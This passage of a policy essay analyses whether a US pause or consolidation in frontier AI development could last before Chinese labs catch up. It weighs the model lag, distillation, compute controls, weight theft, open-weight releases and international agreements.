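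Amodei's proposed pause would extend beyond the United States. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article by Alberto, describes three stages: independent evaluators would first work inside AI companies, then laboratories in the United States and other democracies would coordinate, and finally some international coordination would include China. The table suggests why the last stage matters, since even the most favourable estimate covers only the first of Amodei's two years.

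Slowing down would give the US project as much extra time as stopping. If the project worked at half speed and China kept its pace from seven months behind, China would catch up after 14 months. By then the project would have done seven months' worth of work, so it would have gained seven extra months, the same as if it had stopped completely. A slower pace spreads the extra time over more levels of capability, which may be more useful than using it all at one level.

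### How much the pause stops outsiders from copying

The result depends more on copying than on which published estimate of the lag is right. For a 12-month pause, it makes little difference whether the lag is five months, as for Kimi K3, or nine, because outsiders arrive before the end in both cases. The months until they arrive can be written as

arrival = present lag + (share of copying removed × months gained by copying)

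To keep outsiders from catching up for 12 months, the United States would need a pause that removes about three-quarters of what Chinese labs gain by copying. If the lag is seven months and copying shortens it by 6.5 months, the pause must remove 77% of that benefit. If the true lag is nine months and compute alone would account for a lag of 13, copying shortens it by only four months, and the pause must remove 75% of the benefit.

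A pause would by itself stop outsiders from questioning the paused model or training on its answers, and US companies would stop producing newer models to learn from. But Chinese labs could still copy US models already released, which would be only a little weaker than the paused one. They could also keep buying cheaper training data and reading published research. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which Chinese resellers provide access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' prompts and the model's answers as training data.

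Outsiders' progress during a pause would therefore depend partly on how long the US project had already been withholding its models. If it had released nothing for six months, outsiders would have to make the last six months of progress without a stronger model to learn from. If it had released a model nearly as good as its best one the week before, they could close most of the gap by copying that model.

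The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the present US lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. On that estimate, the first outsider would catch up just as a 12-month pause ended. The one-year figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, since no leading country has ever halted.

Theft could make all these figures irrelevant. The AI Futures Project warns that US companies are far from secure against a determined foreign state. If Chinese agents stole the paused model's weights, the lag at that level would disappear within days. A merged project would have fewer sites to guard, but it would be a single, much more valuable target. The AI Futures Project suggests that a country could come out of a slowdown with a larger lead if it used the time to improve its security.

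The United States would also have to know when outsiders were getting close. The AI Futures Project says US companies could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. That requires a reliable, current measure of Chinese progress, which published estimates have not always provided. Just after the release of Kimi K3, Chow wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", but it was about five months on Epoch's index. A government that followed the headlines would have ended its pause too early, though it could also have ended it too late if it had relied only on released models.

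### Whether every month counts

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, opposed slowing down, arguing that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." 80,000 Hours, which quotes him, says the worry behind this position is that if the United States slowed down and China didn't, an authoritarian government could be the first to build the most powerful technology in history.

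Sacks's numbers were reasonable, but they don't rule out a short pause. A country that leads by six to nine months could pause for three months and still be ahead, though not for 18. The lead also helps only if somebody uses it. If the US projects race until the last moment and one of them loses control of its AI, the US will not have benefited from being first. 80,000 Hours adds that Sacks had pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every month of the lead matters.

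His argument is stronger against a long pause than against ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists safety advocates' requests to companies, such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model can hack critical infrastructure, and calls them relatively cheap. Meeting these requests would preserve almost all of the US lead but would not change the number of frontier AI projects.

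Slowing down has drawbacks beyond the lost months of lead. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a discussion recorded after Amodei's essay, mentions medical treatments that an 18-month pause might delay. IFP supports preparing for a slowdown but calls "pacing" a vague term and writes that nobody should take a decision to slow AI progress lightly.

### Spending the lead or preserving it

ChinaTalk examined two ways the United States could slow AI development without China's agreement. The first is to limit what companies put into development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk concluded that the United States would then lose a large part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

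Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a project that loses half of its compute loses much less than half of its progress. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a US project would fall back by about three months if it halved its training compute, and by nearly 11 months if it cut it to a tenth. The actual delay could be longer, because less compute also means fewer experiments.

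The second way lets companies keep developing models but makes them wait longer to release them. In ChinaTalk's example, following US models saves Chinese labs about six months, and US labs hold their models for an extra six months. Chinese labs would then lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the true gap might stay the same or widen. mtslive's *America First* reaches a similar conclusion about coordination among US labs but describes it as speculation.

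Delaying releases doesn't slow development, which is a problem for anyone worried about losing control of AI. The dangerous system would still exist inside just as many laboratories, and just as early. Delays would help a consolidation mainly as preparation for a pause. By holding models back first, US developers could reduce what Chinese labs copy, and a later pause would then last longer before anyone caught up.

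The AI Futures Project proposes limits on development itself, in rough order of difficulty:

- A temporary pause would stop all improvement of frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers.
- A compute rule would reserve, for example, 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish. Only 5% would remain for improving capabilities.
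- An age limit would let companies use only older models, perhaps those trained at least nine months earlier, to help with AI research. The group offers this as an alternative to the compute rule.
- A risk limit would cap the chance of catastrophe that each company may create, as judged by several independent assessors.

The group gives example numbers for the risk limit. Assessors might judge that racing from fully automated programming to AI that outperforms top experts would carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. The United States might reduce that risk to around 40% while staying ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the limit works out to roughly 1% a month.

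These numbers also illustrate the case for a merger. If each company independently created a 1% risk every month, the total risk over 18 months would be about 42% with three companies and about 17% with one. The merged company could take longer than 18 months, but the lag limits how much longer.

Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) divides the options for pacing AI development into input limits, which reduce the resources that go into development; safety gates, which require a company to meet set standards before it continues; and speed limits, which cap progress over a given period. He recommends combining them in sequence, partly because companies could easily get round input limits. ChinaTalk also credits Avi Parrack of Forethought with laying out how the United States might pace its AI development.

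Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks concern about China is no longer enough to keep US politicians from acting alone. He expects some kind of pacing soon, and fears that without a prepared plan the government would choose something crude, such as shutting down a lab or two. He rejects a full pause followed by a restart because he thinks it would leave the country worse off.

Speed limits and pauses need an agreed way to measure capability. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argued in *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. The AI Futures Project suggests using something like Epoch's index plus some private tests. But because the index averages over many subjects, a merged project that stopped at a certain overall score might already have passed the dangerous level in hacking or AI research.

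### Whether tighter controls could provide the time

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues that the United States could lengthen its lead. The paper claims that it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" if the United States and its allies stop unauthorized distillation and Chinese access to US chips through smuggling and foreign data centres. The November rule has since partly addressed the use of foreign data centres.

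The compute formula offers a rough test of the claim. If Chinese labs lost the roughly 45% of their compute that IFP attributes to remote access and smuggling, IFP's 16-fold compute ratio would become 29-fold. The expected lead would then be about 16 months without distillation, but only about nine if distillation still cut it by 6.5 months. The lower half of Anthropic's range is plausible if the government and the companies almost completely stop distillation as well as remote access and smuggling.

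A 24-month lead would require about 170 times as much computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. At the 2027 level, a Chinese industry that depended entirely on Huawei could face a 50-fold gap, or a lag of about 18 months under the formula. Chinese labs will not be in that position soon, because they have large stocks of Nvidia chips. The calculation also ignores the other benefits of following.

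Anthropic presents the lead mainly as a way for democracies to set the rules for AI. But it also argues that close competition discourages safety work, because companies release models too quickly and governments hesitate to regulate them. A 16-month lead would allow a 12-month pause with some margin. If US companies instead used the longer lead to race one another, the lead would not reduce the number of critical attempts.

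### Whether a later attempt is safer

One reply to the problem of outsiders is that a second attempt is less dangerous than the first. By the time a Chinese lab reaches a given level of capability, the US project has worked at that level for months. Its staff know what such a system can do, may have found ways to control it, and have had time to warn others.

Mythos Preview offers some evidence for this. Anthropic gave selected partners access in April 2026 to look for flaws in their own software. That month, according to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025. A Chinese model that reached the same level in 2027 would find fewer of those bugs to exploit.

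This works well for dangers that defenders can reduce in advance. It works less well for a loss of control, because even if the US project learned to control its own system, that would protect nobody from a Chinese system whose developers didn't use the same methods. The US project could publish its safety methods, and Chinese labs would have good reason to adopt them, but less reason if the methods slowed training or made the model less useful.

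A more advanced US system might also help contain a later failure elsewhere, but only if the US project keeps advancing. If it pauses, then when the first Chinese lab catches up, the US project will understand its own model better but won't have a stronger one. The argument therefore supports a moderate slowdown better than a complete stop.

Followers may also take less care over safety than the leader. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. It also cites an independent assessment in which Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to CBRN weapons far less often than US frontier models. CAISI had found a similar weakness in DeepSeek's models.

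These measures cover publication and refusal, but they don't show how well a lab could control a system that resisted it. A Chinese lab might run tests without publishing them. The release of Astra shows that US companies don't always wait for reassuring tests either. Still, the smaller Chinese labs need frequent releases to raise money, so they have little reason to spend several months on tests.

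Copying may add to the danger. A lab that trains on a US model's answers can acquire some of the model's abilities without repeating the experiments from which the US company learned how the model fails. The lab could then reach a dangerous level of capability with less understanding than the US company had at the same point. There is no direct evidence that this has happened.

### What open weights do to a consolidation

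Open release is a larger problem for a consolidation than the lag. Consolidation reduces the number of organizations that can build a dangerous system, but if one Chinese lab publishes the weights of such a system, other organizations can run it without building their own. Since deployment can also be a critical attempt, a single release could create far more attempts than the consolidation prevented.

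In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht considered a scenario in which open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months. Every terrorist group and hostile state could then have the leader's abilities four months later, and US companies would have only those four months to sell each model before a free one undercut it. A merged project that depended on sales would therefore lose income during a long pause, just when it needed to pay for tests. ChinaTalk responds that Chinese labs would not necessarily gain the revenue that US companies lost.

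Fewer people could run a model right away than could download it. Most individuals could not run a model that needs as many chips as Kimi K3, but states, companies and well-funded criminals could. Users can also rent chips, and developers usually find ways to make the same abilities cheaper over time.

Washington has considered restricting Chinese open-weight models in the United States, according to Chow. Restrictions might protect US companies' sales and keep insecure models out of American businesses, but they would not remove copies people had already downloaded or stop anyone from running the models abroad.

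Chinese companies decide whether to publish their models, though the Chinese government can intervene. Anthropic notes that Chinese labs seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* discusses whether Beijing would license, lock down or freely release a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. It notes that White House alarm over Mythos had led to what amounted to a licensing system for frontier models. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in June 2026 that China would have a Mythos-level model before the end of the year.

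If Beijing reacted as Washington did, the only developers outside a US consolidation would be a handful of companies controlled by one government. The consolidation could tolerate that more easily, because there would be few attempts and a government to negotiate with. If Chinese labs continued to publish everything, the lag would be the time before almost anyone with enough chips could get the capability.

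### Bringing Chinese labs into the arrangement

The AI Futures Project expects domestic pacing to provide at most about a year of extra time, whereas an international agreement could provide years and perhaps decades. Its preferred plan, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, depends on a joint system of AI regulation with China. Such an agreement would remove the main weakness in the 12-month example, because the nearest outsiders would stop too.

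Each government would have to check that the other was keeping its promises. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing US and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, with wide physical access and permission to read internal messages and work records. This would need no new technology, but companies would have to open their offices to a rival state's inspectors, who could learn valuable secrets. Inspection would be easier with a few large projects than with a dozen scattered ones.

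Anthropic thinks productive talks with China are most likely when the United States has a large advantage, and Fist and colleagues also want to extend the lead to increase US influence in negotiations. But measures that extend the lead can make China less willing to talk. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI development, according to Alberto. Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

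The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could begin a pause without an agreement, because China might follow for its own safety. If the merged project stopped for three or four months, it would learn whether Chinese labs slow down when they have less to copy. It would probably still be ahead when it resumed, provided nobody had stolen the model.
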